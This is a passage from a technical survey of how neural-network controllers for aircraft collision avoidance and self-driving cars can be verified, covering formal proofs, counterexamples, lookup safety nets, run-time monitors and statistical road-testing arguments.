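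Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, report that 34 of the 45 networks fail property 2, one fewer than the Reluplex result. Rounding error in Reluplex might explain the difference. They also point out that a yes-or-no answer doesn't show whether a network fails on one input or on millions. For one of the networks, they estimated with at least 99% confidence that between 2.35% and 5.22% of the inputs covered by the property violate it. The estimate took four hours, while an exact count hadn't finished after 24 hours.

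Reluplex can also prove that small changes to an input never change the advisory. The time this takes depends heavily on the size of the changes allowed. For one of the five inputs that Katz and colleagues tested, the proof took 6 seconds when each quantity could change by up to 0.01 and four hours when it could change by up to 0.1. Proving a similar property for all inputs at once requires two copies of the network side by side, and they succeeded only with small networks.

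### Why a correct output does not guarantee a safe flight

All ten are open-loop properties, meaning each concerns a single output for a range of inputs. Closed-loop safety concerns the whole encounter, in which each advisory moves the aircraft and so changes the next input. Julian and Kochenderfer call the open-loop properties "sanity checks" that don't guarantee safety over time.

Property 3 requires a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, and Reluplex proved it for all 42 networks tested. But the formal definition covers only distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the two aircraft closing at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same altitude, they will be within 500 feet of each other in less than 0.7 seconds. A strong turn would move the aircraft sideways by less than 20 feet in that time, so the networks' advice is right but comes far too late to help.

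A timely turn isn't enough if the next advisory reverses it. A network that alternated between strong left and strong right every second would satisfy property 3 while the aircraft flew almost straight ahead.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran set out to prove closed-loop safety for the same 45 networks. To make the conditions as favourable as they could, they assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. A real system would face much harder conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

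The method starts from near mid-air collisions and works backwards. It divides all the possible collision states into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, a program calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier under each possible advisory. It then runs the networks on those earlier states and keeps only the ones where the networks would have given that advisory. It repeats this second by second. If no earlier states are left, that group of collisions can't happen. If the program reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, a distance at which the system isn't yet active, it has found an ordinary starting position that ends in a near collision.

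Checking every state this way would be impossible if positions and speeds could take any value, so Bak and Tran quantised the system. They rounded positions to steps of 500 feet, speeds to steps of 100 feet per second and headings to steps of 1.5 degrees before passing them to the network. That leaves a finite number of inputs, so the program can run the network on each one. Whenever the program found a dangerous path, they replayed it on the original system without rounding. If the original system was safe on that path, they halved the steps and searched again.

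The attempted proof failed because the search found a counterexample, usually in less than a minute, and the original system failed on it too. In one counterexample, the aircraft was flying at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve this.

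Another counterexample is more worrying, because the system itself causes the danger. The intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the aircraft flies at 114 and is already moving away from the intruder's path. If both had flown straight, they would have passed about 4,250 feet apart, as calculated from the starting positions that Bak and Tran list. For the first seven seconds the system correctly advises "clear of conflict". Then it advises a weak right turn and keeps the aircraft turning right for most of a minute, back into the intruder's path. The two aircraft end up 254 feet apart.

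A low overall collision rate can hide such cases. Designers usually compare the number of near collisions with and without the system, and a system that prevents many can still cause a few new ones.

A third case suggests a flaw in the design. An intruder flying at only 390 feet per second closes in on an even slower aircraft over 159 seconds. Near the end, the intruder passes directly behind it, and the angle of the intruder's direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although its position has hardly changed. At that moment the advice switches from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran think the jump probably caused the near collision.

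### What the proof covers and what simulation missed

Many of the counterexamples involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the aircraft's speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With finer rounding, the proof succeeded, covering 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. When they lowered the range to 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a counterexample in the original system at 964.

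The proof has narrow limits. A speed of 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h, faster than airliners cruise. The proof also applies only to the quantised system, not to the original networks. A manufacturer could build the rounding into the aircraft so that the proof would apply. Bak and Tran think this could also make certification easier, because the system would then behave like a large lookup table. They checked for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. They say the method could be extended to cover the time in between.

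*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed a method that covers every instant. It applied the method to a smaller problem, with both aircraft at the same altitude, speeds fixed at 700 and 600 feet per second, and sensors that detect the intruder at 8,000 feet.

Bak and Tran compared their search with ordinary testing by running batches of 1.5 million random simulations under the same ideal conditions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, they found an average of 17 unsafe paths per batch, or about one in 88,000 simulations. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07 per batch, so most batches had none.

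| | Random simulation (150 million runs of each kind) | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest own speed in an unsafe case, same altitude | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Fastest own speed in an unsafe case, altitudes differing at first | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |
| Slowest intruder in an unsafe case, same altitude | 928 ft/s | 390 ft/s |

The backward search shows that the system is dangerous in a much wider range of encounters than those between a very fast intruder and a slow aircraft. An engineer who relied on the simulations might miss the others. However, neither method estimates how often these encounters would occur in real traffic. The simulations drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole permitted range, but a drone flying at 114 feet per second may rarely meet an aircraft going almost ten times as fast.

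The counterexamples are also stronger evidence than the proof, because both assume perfect sensors and a predictable intruder. Failures under these assumptions can't be blamed on difficult conditions, but a proof under them doesn't show what the networks would do with noisy sensors or an intruder that turns.

### A proof for a simpler system

Julian and Kochenderfer proved closed-loop safety in 2019 for HCAS, the simplified open-source version of ACAS Xu. They worked forwards in time instead of backwards. They divided the possible encounters into 74.1 million small cells and used a verification tool to find every advisory the networks could give anywhere in each cell. This took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. They then calculated every cell the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. The set never included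 a near mid-air collision, and the aircraft always stayed at least 1,046 feet apart.

Since the method includes every advisory possible in a cell, it overestimates where the aircraft can go. A successful proof therefore applies to the real networks without rounding their inputs. If the proof fails, the networks may still be safe, because the dangerous path may exist only in the overestimate.

The guarantee covers only aircraft flying at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, with the intruder flying straight and the other aircraft turning at exactly the assumed rate. Allowing the turn rates to vary slightly made the proof fail. Julian and Kochenderfer restored it for variations of up to 0.2 degrees per second by retraining the networks to alert more readily, which increased the number of alerts. The proof also failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed.

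When the researchers allowed for sensor errors of up to 5% in the intruder's position, the calculation took about a hundred times as long and still couldn't establish safety. In many cells the networks could advise either strong left or strong right, so in principle they could keep reversing their advice until the aircraft collided. A similar problem appeared in a companion system that tells aircraft to climb or descend, when the researchers assumed that the pilot responds up to three seconds late. They added a rule to that system that blocks a second reversal, and the proof then succeeded.

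Even a better tool could not remove all of these conditions. An intruder that is faster than the aircraft and chases it will eventually catch it, whatever the system advises. Any proof of collision avoidance must therefore assume limits on what the intruder can do, and only data on real traffic can show how often intruders stay within them.

### Choosing the property and trusting the arithmetic

People also have to decide what to prove, usually without a complete specification of the network's behaviour. The ACAS Xu networks at least have the score table as a reference, but a property written for them can still be wrong. After 35 networks failed Property 2, the researchers concluded that the behaviour was acceptable, which suggests that the property was too strict.

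Clavière and colleagues prove a property of the whole system: that the aircraft never come too close. Everyone can agree on that requirement, and it avoids having to specify the right advisory for each state. But the proof depends on a model of how the aircraft fly, and that model may be wrong.

A more technical objection is that proofs treat numbers as exact, while computers store them with limited precision. Reluplex itself uses rounded arithmetic, because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. It regularly measures the accumulated error and recalculates if it exceeds 0.000001, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct result. They suggest replaying the solution in exact arithmetic, or producing proofs that a separate program can check.

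The problem was still causing difficulties in 2026. The organisers of an annual competition for verification tools used to accept counterexamples that broke a property's limits by a tiny amount. One tool could then prove a property while another found a counterexample to it, and both answers could count as correct, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Under the new rules, the input must satisfy the limits exactly, and a counterexample whose output is off by up to 0.0001 can't overturn another tool's proof. Borderline cases may still give different results on different software.

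Some methods avoid this weakness. The competing tool PyRAT accounts for rounding when it calculates its limits. Bak and Tran's method only runs the network, so its results include whatever rounding the network produces. Running the network helps only if the aircraft's computer rounds the same way as the one used for the proof.

Proofs of this kind do not cover hardware faults. Each proof applies to a function with particular weights, and a flipped bit in a weight changes that function. Retraining also changes the function, so each new version of a network needs a new proof.

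### How large a network can be

The best tools can now verify networks much larger than an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 neurons. α,β-CROWN, which won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition in 2025 and 2026, uses a graphics processor to calculate upper and lower limits for each layer's values. It splits the problem into cases only where those limits are too loose to settle whether the property holds. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that α,β-CROWN took part in every benchmark.

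The benchmarks range from the ACAS Xu networks to VGG-16, an image-recognition network with about 138 million parameters. They also include a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network. VGG-16 is about 550 times the size of NVIDIA's 2016 steering network, so the number of parameters alone doesn't make the steering network too large to verify. NVIDIA's newer driving models have up to 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGG-16.

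A tool can enter a benchmark without solving all of it, and it scores nothing for questions it can't answer in time. Each benchmark has a total limit of six hours, which could allow 3.6 minutes for each of 100 questions. The developers of another tool, NNV, use a statistical method that works better on larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

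The size of a network also matters less than the property an engineer wants to prove. For an image network, engineers typically try to prove that its answer stays the same when every pixel of one picture changes slightly. That claim is much narrower than the ACAS Xu properties, which cover ranges of distances, speeds and directions.

Nobody appears to have published a proof that an end-to-end driving network steers safely on real roads. Ladner and colleagues write that deep-learning systems, including those for autonomous driving, "largely lack formal guarantees on their behavior". The methods that worked for collision avoidance rely on the network having few inputs. Each ACAS Xu network has five, while NVIDIA's 2016 network has 39,600, three for each of 13,200 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be more than 10³⁹⁷³ possible images.

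A closed-loop proof would also need a model of how the camera image changes as the car moves, for every road, vehicle and kind of weather. Verifiers can handle simpler car controllers. Kaulen and colleagues give the example of a network that keeps a car at a safe distance and could work from a few measurements, such as distance and speed.

For a camera-based network, engineers could more realistically try to prove that small changes in brightness never change the steering angle by more than, say, one degree. Such a proof would rule out some sudden swerves. It wouldn't show that the network steers correctly, because a network that ignored the camera and always steered straight ahead would also stay within that limit.

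## Third view: a checked fallback must stand beside the network

A system can be safe even if its neural network makes mistakes, as long as a simpler component catches them in time. Engineers then have to check that component and the switch between it and the network, but they don't have to prove anything about the network.

Aviation already relies on fallbacks, including collision avoidance. Katz and colleagues describe how mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 led the United States to require large aircraft to carry equipment that advises the crew independently of air traffic control.

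A fallback can do less than the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a classic design called Simplex, in which a monitor switches control from an advanced controller to a simple, verified one. The simple controller may be slow or uncomfortable, but it must keep the vehicle safe within a stated range of conditions.

### How a safety net works

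A safety net for collision avoidance is a stored list of the right advisories for the states where the network gets them wrong. Engineers build it before the aircraft flies. They run the network on every state in the score table, compare its advisory with the table's, and store each state where the two differ, along with the table's advisory. In flight, a checking program first looks for the current state in the list. If it is there, the system issues the stored advisory. Otherwise, it runs the network.

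If the network matches the table in 98 of 100 states, the list holds the other two, and the combined system matches the table in all 100. Christensen and colleagues point out that this works even with a poor network, though the list must be longer.

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, De Grancey and colleagues applied the idea to ranges of states. They divided the possible encounters into boxes with the table's grid points at the corners, then used verification tools to find every advisory the network might give inside each box. If one of those advisories didn't appear at any corner, they added the box to the safety net.

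A fast, approximate tool took about 15 minutes to go through 304,000 boxes, with one fixed speed for each aircraft and no vertical separation. Slower tools, including Reluplex, then spent 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it had left undecided. Covering every combination of speeds would require about 37 million boxes and, at the same pace, eight to ten months of computing.

The networks matched the table less often when the aircraft were close together. When the aircraft are more than 10,000 feet apart, 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict". When they are less than 5,000 feet apart, only 15% are, and most of the rest are strong left or right turns. The system is therefore most likely to need the stored list in the most dangerous encounters.

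### The 2026 comparison of designs

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center looked for the network design that minimizes the combined size of the network and its list. They used HCAS, the simplified system that advises turns, and its companion VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. HCAS has 40 networks with about 54,000 states each, and VCAS has nine with about 4.1 million each.

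They tested networks with two to seven layers and 25 to 200 neurons per layer, tried three activation functions, and trained each design five times. They also compared networks that learn every advisory's score with networks that learn only which advisory scores best. The best designs had three to five layers of about 50 to 100 neurons and learned only the best advisory. ReLU did better than the other two activation functions.

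| System | Networks | Stored list | Total | States the networks get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS (turns) | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB | 99.65% |
| VCAS (climbs and descents) | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB | 97.77% |

Both systems would fit in the memory of a recent flight management computer. On a desktop processor, they took 20 and 46 millionths of a second per answer, far less than the one second available.

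Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4,096 MiB they give for a version of ACAS X that uses only tables. HCAS is about 860 times smaller than that version, and VCAS is about 18 times smaller. But the 4,096 MiB figure is for the full system, and HCAS and VCAS are much simpler, so most of the HCAS reduction comes from the simplification.

### When a list of exceptions saves memory

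A larger network usually makes fewer mistakes, so it needs a shorter list. Each entry has to identify a state and give the right advisory. Christensen and colleagues calculate that an HCAS entry could take 13 bytes, but it took about 210 in their software because they stored the list in a searchable form.

| Network | Its size | States it gets wrong | Total with 13-byte entries | Total with 210-byte entries |
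|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 kB | 30,000 | 410 kB | 6,320 kB |
| Medium | 80 kB | 5,000 | 145 kB | 1,130 kB |
| Large | 320 kB | 3,000 | 359 kB | 950 kB |

The medium network is best when entries are compact, because the large one adds 240 kB to save 26 kB of list. If entries are bulky, each mistake takes more space to store, so the large network is best.

The engineers could also do without a network and store the winning advisory for every state in order, at one byte each, which would take 1,000 kB here. With bulky entries, only the large network takes less space, and the difference is small.

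The same calculation raises a problem for the 2026 study. HCAS has about 2.15 million states, so a plain list of winning advisories would take about 2 MiB, less than half the size of the safety net. For VCAS, the list would take about 35 MiB, compared with 223 MiB for the safety net. The plain list would lose nothing by comparison, since these networks don't keep the scores either. Christensen and colleagues estimate that compact entries would shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB. Packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the plain list to about 17 MiB.

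Christensen and colleagues present their work as a demonstration of the method. The balance could change for the full ACAS Xu, where a plain list would need more than a gigabyte for each part of the table. Even there, however, Boniol and colleagues put a network with its safety net at 65 megabytes or more per table, while their exact decision diagrams take less than 3 megabytes.

Dropping the scores also has a cost, because ACAS X needs them when its sensors are uncertain or several intruders are nearby.

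### Between the grid points

The 2026 guarantee of 100% agreement applies only at grid points. In flight, the system rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point before it uses the list or the network. This preserves the guarantee but brings back the abrupt changes in advice that the Stanford network had smoothed out.

The 2021 method covers every point inside a box, but it is less strict. If the table gives "weak left" at some corners and "clear of conflict" at others, the network is allowed to give either one anywhere in the box. The table gave the same advisory at every corner in 87% of the boxes, so this leeway matters only in the other 13%.

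The right answer inside a box is also hard to define. ACAS X normally blends the scores of the surrounding grid points, and *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) shows that an advisory can score highest in the middle of a box without scoring highest at any corner. Suppose that at one grid point a left turn scores 10, flying straight 7 and a right turn 0, while at the next the two turns swap scores. Halfway between them, each turn scores 5 and flying straight still scores 7. The 2021 method would count flying straight as a disagreement, although the blended table would give that advisory.

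### When the table itself is wrong

Even a perfect safety net reproduces the table's mistakes, and aircraft that followed the table in the Stanford simulations still had some near mid-air collisions.

Jeannin and colleagues worked with the ACAS X team to look for such mistakes in a development version of the airliner table. For each advisory, they worked out where an intruder could be without any risk of a near mid-air collision, and proved the result with theorem-proving software. They then compared these safe regions with the table's advice at each of 648.6 billion combinations of grid values.

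Assuming the pilot reacts after three seconds, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the total. In each, the table's advisory might lead to a near mid-air collision, but another advisory would provably avoid it. The other 97.7% aren't all safe, because they include states where no advisory meets the safety conditions.

In one counterexample, following the table's advice leads to a collision. An aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If both continued, they would pass each other's altitude well before they met. But the table's advice is not to climb, so the pilot levels off, and about 20 seconds later the intruder descends into the aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues traced the problem mainly to inaccurate timing estimates in the table, which the developers then began improving.

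The count of 15.2 billion counterexamples overstates the danger because the researchers assumed that the pilot follows the first advisory forever, while ACAS X often corrects its advice later. When they allowed for one later advisory, between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on how they modelled the pilot. The higher figure is 0.14% of all the cases they checked.

In other ways the analysis was lenient, because it assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, criticise earlier work on TCAS and ACAS X for restricting the intruder so severely.

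Boniol and colleagues checked the ACAS Xu turn tables against the ten properties from the Reluplex study, and at least one of the five tables broke four of them. Two of the four were the rule against strong turns when the vertical separation is large and the rule that calls for a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The other two concern scores, which the decision diagrams don't store, so those results may not be directly comparable with the Reluplex ones.

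Engineers must then decide whether the table or the property is wrong. If the table is the specification, a network that copies it is correct by definition, even when it turns the aircraft the wrong way. The safety net contains some wrong answers if the specification is instead the set of properties.

### Monitors that take control

Jeannin and colleagues suggested several ways to use their safe regions in ACAS X. One was to have the system check each advisory in flight and replace any that fell outside its safe region. Unlike a safety net, this kind of run-time monitor doesn't require anyone to list the network's mistakes in advance, because it only has to detect a dangerous situation when it arises.

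Engineers at Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, proposed this for learned components in *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020). They accept that such a component may still behave unexpectedly, as long as the monitor prevents this from affecting safety. In an example from Cofer (2023), a verification tool showed that a Boeing collision-avoidance network always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction. But it didn't turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

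The monitor must switch to the fallback early enough for it to work. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second towards a boundary it must not cross, and its fallback is to brake at 4 metres per second squared. Braking takes 50 metres. If the switch takes half a second, the drone covers another 10 metres, so the monitor must start the switch at least 60 metres from the boundary.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew on a modified F-16 fighter in September 2024. Its fallback was a level turn of 180 degrees. The computer kept predicting what would happen if the aircraft began that turn immediately, and it recorded the smallest margin, h, to any limit along the way. It then mixed the pilot's command with the fallback's:

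command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β determines how early the monitor intervenes. With β = 0.01 per foot, for example, the pilot has more than 99% of the control at a margin of 500 feet. The fallback has 37% at 100 feet and full control at zero. Because control shifts gradually, the aircraft doesn't lurch.

The monitor passed all 14 test points over five flights, including some in which the pilot tried to exceed the limits. In one, it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. In another, the acceleration briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft took a moment to respond to the computer. The mathematical guarantee assumes a simplified aircraft in still air, so small differences like this are expected.

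A pilot trying to break the limits is a reasonable substitute for a faulty network, but the tests didn't include a network. According to Tinker Air Force Base's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the same aircraft carried an outside supplier's autonomous agent in April 2026, in a test programme that also covered safety rules for keeping autonomous vehicles within set limits.

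All the limits in the 2024 flights applied to the aircraft's own altitude, position and acceleration, which its instruments measure directly. A monitor for collision avoidance or driving must also track the positions of other aircraft or road users.

### Why a steering network can't have a safety net

The safety net requires a table of right answers, but for NVIDIA's steering network, engineers have only recordings of how people drove. If the network steers half a degree further left than the driver did, either may be right. Engineers can't identify all of the network's mistakes, so they can't store them all.

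The inputs are a problem too. An HCAS entry identifies an encounter with three numbers, but an entry for the steering network would have to store an image of 39,600 values. That entry would be of little use, because the car will almost certainly never see exactly the same image again. Even a cloud that made the road slightly darker would prevent a match.

Car engineers can still write partial specifications, such as "keep far enough back to stop" or "don't leave the road". A monitor can use these to reject some dangerous steering angles, although they don't identify the best one.

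### Safe distances

The best-known rules of this kind are called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published them in 2017. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r t + ½at² + (v_r + at)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at rate B. The rear car takes t seconds to respond and accelerates at rate a during that time, then brakes at rate b, the least braking it is guaranteed to apply. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

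Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with t = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 30 + 1 + 128 = 159 metres and the front car about 56, so the safe distance is about 103 metres.

That is a gap of more than three seconds, and in busy traffic other drivers would keep moving into it. If the rear car is assumed to brake as hard as the front one, with b = 8, the distance falls to 39 metres. The proof works for both distances, but the shorter one is safe only if the car can brake that hard on a wet road with worn tyres. Developers have to choose these numbers, and they can't use the formula to check which are realistic.

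The monitor can apply the formula with a few lines of ordinary code, which engineers can check completely. If the network's planned path would bring the car too close, the monitor brakes. The published rules also cover sideways distances, right of way and pedestrians who may be hidden, though these rules involve more assumptions about how other people behave.

### Emergency braking, backup computers and the minimal-risk stop

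Many cars already have a simple fallback, automatic emergency braking, which uses radar, cameras or both to detect an imminent collision and then applies the brakes. It only needs to detect that something solid is in the way, not plan a route or recognise a lane. It can protect against a driving network's mistakes if it has its own sensors and computer.

In 2018, an Uber test car driving without a checked fallback struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own automated system was driving, so that the two wouldn't interfere with each other. Simulations by Volvo, which made the car, suggested that the built-in system would have prevented the collision in most of the variations tested.

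Emergency braking doesn't help if the main computer stops altogether, because the car still has to steer. Three identical computers could vote, as in the first view, but a cheaper design has one backup computer with simpler software. Waymo's safety reports describe backup steering, braking and power, and a second computer that runs constantly in the background and can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails.

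The backup only has to reach a minimal-risk condition, usually a stop where the car is unlikely to cause a collision. In a level 4 car, the system must do this without help from a person. Braking gently from 108 km/h, at 3 metres per second squared, takes 10 seconds and 150 metres. Even in the simplest stop, the backup must steer competently for those 10 seconds, and it may also have to change lanes to reach the hard shoulder.

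For an aircraft, even "clear of conflict" isn't a safe default, since continuing straight may lead to a collision. This may be why the collision-avoidance studies use parts of the original table as the fallback.

### Does the monitor see what the network misses?

A monitor can only act on the data it receives. If a car's cameras fail to detect a stopped lorry and the monitor uses the same list of detected objects, it calculates the safe distance as if the road were empty and approves the network's path. The car then hits the lorry even though the formula is correct. The aircraft safety net has the same weakness. If the sensors put the intruder in the wrong place, the system looks up the wrong state, and the stored advisory may be as wrong as the network's.

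Designers reply that the monitor should have separate sensors, preferably of a different kind. Radar doesn't depend on daylight, for example, so low sun that blinds the camera won't affect it. How much this helps depends on how often both sensors miss the same obstacle. If each independently misses one obstacle in a thousand, both miss one in a million. But if one in ten of the camera's misses has a cause that also affects the radar, such as an unusually shaped obstacle, both miss at least one in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

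An independent monitor also raises false alarms. If it checks the road 30 times a second and wrongly detects an obstacle once in a million checks, the car brakes hard for no reason about once every nine hours, which could cause a rear-end collision. Designers can require several detections in a row before the car brakes, but at 108 km/h each tenth of a second of delay leaves three metres less for braking.

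Both problems are smaller when the monitor has less to perceive. A monitor can check an aircraft's altitude limit with an altimeter, but to check that a car stays on the road, it must be able to find the road's edge in snow. It may need a neural network of its own to do that. Waymo's validation layer, for example, is AI-based, and isn't the simple, fully checked fallback that this view calls for.

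### When the fallback causes the harm

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her too, and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the taxi had mistaken the impact for a collision from the side. Pulling over would have been a reasonable response to a minor side impact, so the fallback worked as its designers intended, but the car had misjudged the situation.

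Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay still after a similar collision. Staying still isn't always safe either, for example on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. A car therefore needs several fallbacks and a way to choose between them, and each addition makes the fallback system harder to check.

Supporters of this view can reply that a fallback can carry some risk as long as it is safer than leaving the network in control. Engineers can also restrict the network so that a safe fallback is always available. The F-16 monitor did this by stepping in while the turn would still work, and the safe-distance formula does the same for braking. A driving system could likewise be designed not to enter a tunnel with no hard shoulder when one of its computers has failed.

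These precautions cover only the situations engineers thought of. Cruise's engineers could have tested the pull-over manoeuvre on thousands of clear roads without learning how it would behave with a person under the car.

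## Fourth view: test results and the operating record should decide

Supporters of the fourth view would judge a driving network by how much harm it does per mile or per hour, because the crash record includes situations on public roads that the car's engineers never thought of. This measure doesn't require a definition of correct steering, and it works for a network of any size. Engineers can't currently prove that a model with billions of parameters drives safely on real roads, but they can compare its crashes with those of human drivers.

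Deadly failures are rare, so a system has to run for a very long time before their absence is strong evidence that it is safe.

### How long a system must run without failing

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

e^(−λT)

This probability is 5% when λT is about 3, so a system with a failure rate of 3/T would get through T hours without a failure one time in 20. A system with a higher failure rate would do so less often. After T failure-free hours, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/T. Failures during the test raise this limit to about 4.7/T after one and 6.3/T after two.

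To show a failure rate below one per billion hours, a system needs three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years of continuous driving for one car, or 34 years for 10,000 cars.

The rule works for miles as well as hours. NVIDIA's 2016 network steered for 10 miles on a motorway without an intervention, which shows with 95% confidence only that it needed fewer than 0.3 interventions per mile, or 18 per hour at 60 miles per hour. Its score on a typical drive was equivalent to 12 interventions per hour, so the 10 miles don't show that it did better on the motorway.

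In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) at NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers running ten copies side by side would wait about 114,000 years on average for one failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years.

Developers usually fix each bug that testing reveals, so they might hope to predict a program's final reliability from how much each fix improves it. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

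Testing faster than real time helps only if the system receives few inputs in service. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's target requires 16 days of testing for a system that receives one input a month and 1.14 million years for one that receives ten inputs a second. Steering is at the difficult end of this range, since NVIDIA's network processed 30 images a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found diminishing returns from testing in data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time between failures rose 3.6-fold, but the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In some large systems,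 about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini still considered aviation's 10⁻⁹ target meaningful. They calculated that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, which seems a reasonable requirement. But they argued that nobody could show by testing that complex software met the target.

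### Why 275 million miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet must cover

3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

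Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, researchers need about 96 events, because the relative uncertainty is roughly 1.96/√96, or 20%. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would occur over about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through test driving before putting the cars on sale.

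### Ways to shorten the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Suppose they are 90% sure beforehand that it has no dangerous fault, and believe that any such fault would cause a failure about once in a million hours. By Bayes' rule, 2.4 million failure-free hours would raise their confidence from 90% to 99%. This is about a thousandth of three billion hours, but the reduction depends on their assumption about the fault. If the fault caused a failure only once in 100 million hours, they would need 240 million hours. They also need grounds for the initial 90%, such as proofs, code reviews or the record of a similar system.

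Another approach is to count less severe events. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can show a lower injury rate after far fewer miles. To draw a conclusion about deaths, researchers must assume that a similar share of the fleet's crashes is fatal. This assumption would fail for a network that avoided most minor bumps but sometimes failed to see a pedestrian at high speed.

Engineers can simulate billions of miles of driving and concentrate on dangerous situations. If such a situation occurs once in a million miles and the network fails in one simulated case in a hundred, they can estimate one failure per 100 million miles from only a few thousand simulated cases. They must assume that the simulator is realistic, that they know how often the situation occurs, and that they have included every important kind of dangerous situation. The first assumption failed for NVIDIA's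 simulator in 2019, when simulated results improved as real driving got worse.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about how the software handles the mistakes people make, but a set of human crashes can't include new kinds of crash that only a computer would cause.

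In *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026), Levy and Perl proposed turning statistical tests into certificates. A public authority would first set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it applies to. A tool called RoMA would then make many copies of an input, each slightly altered at random, and record the highest score the network gives to a wrong answer for each copy. RoMA fits a bell curve to these scores and uses the curve's tail to estimate how often a wrong answer would score highest. A second tool, gRoMA, averages these estimates over many inputs.

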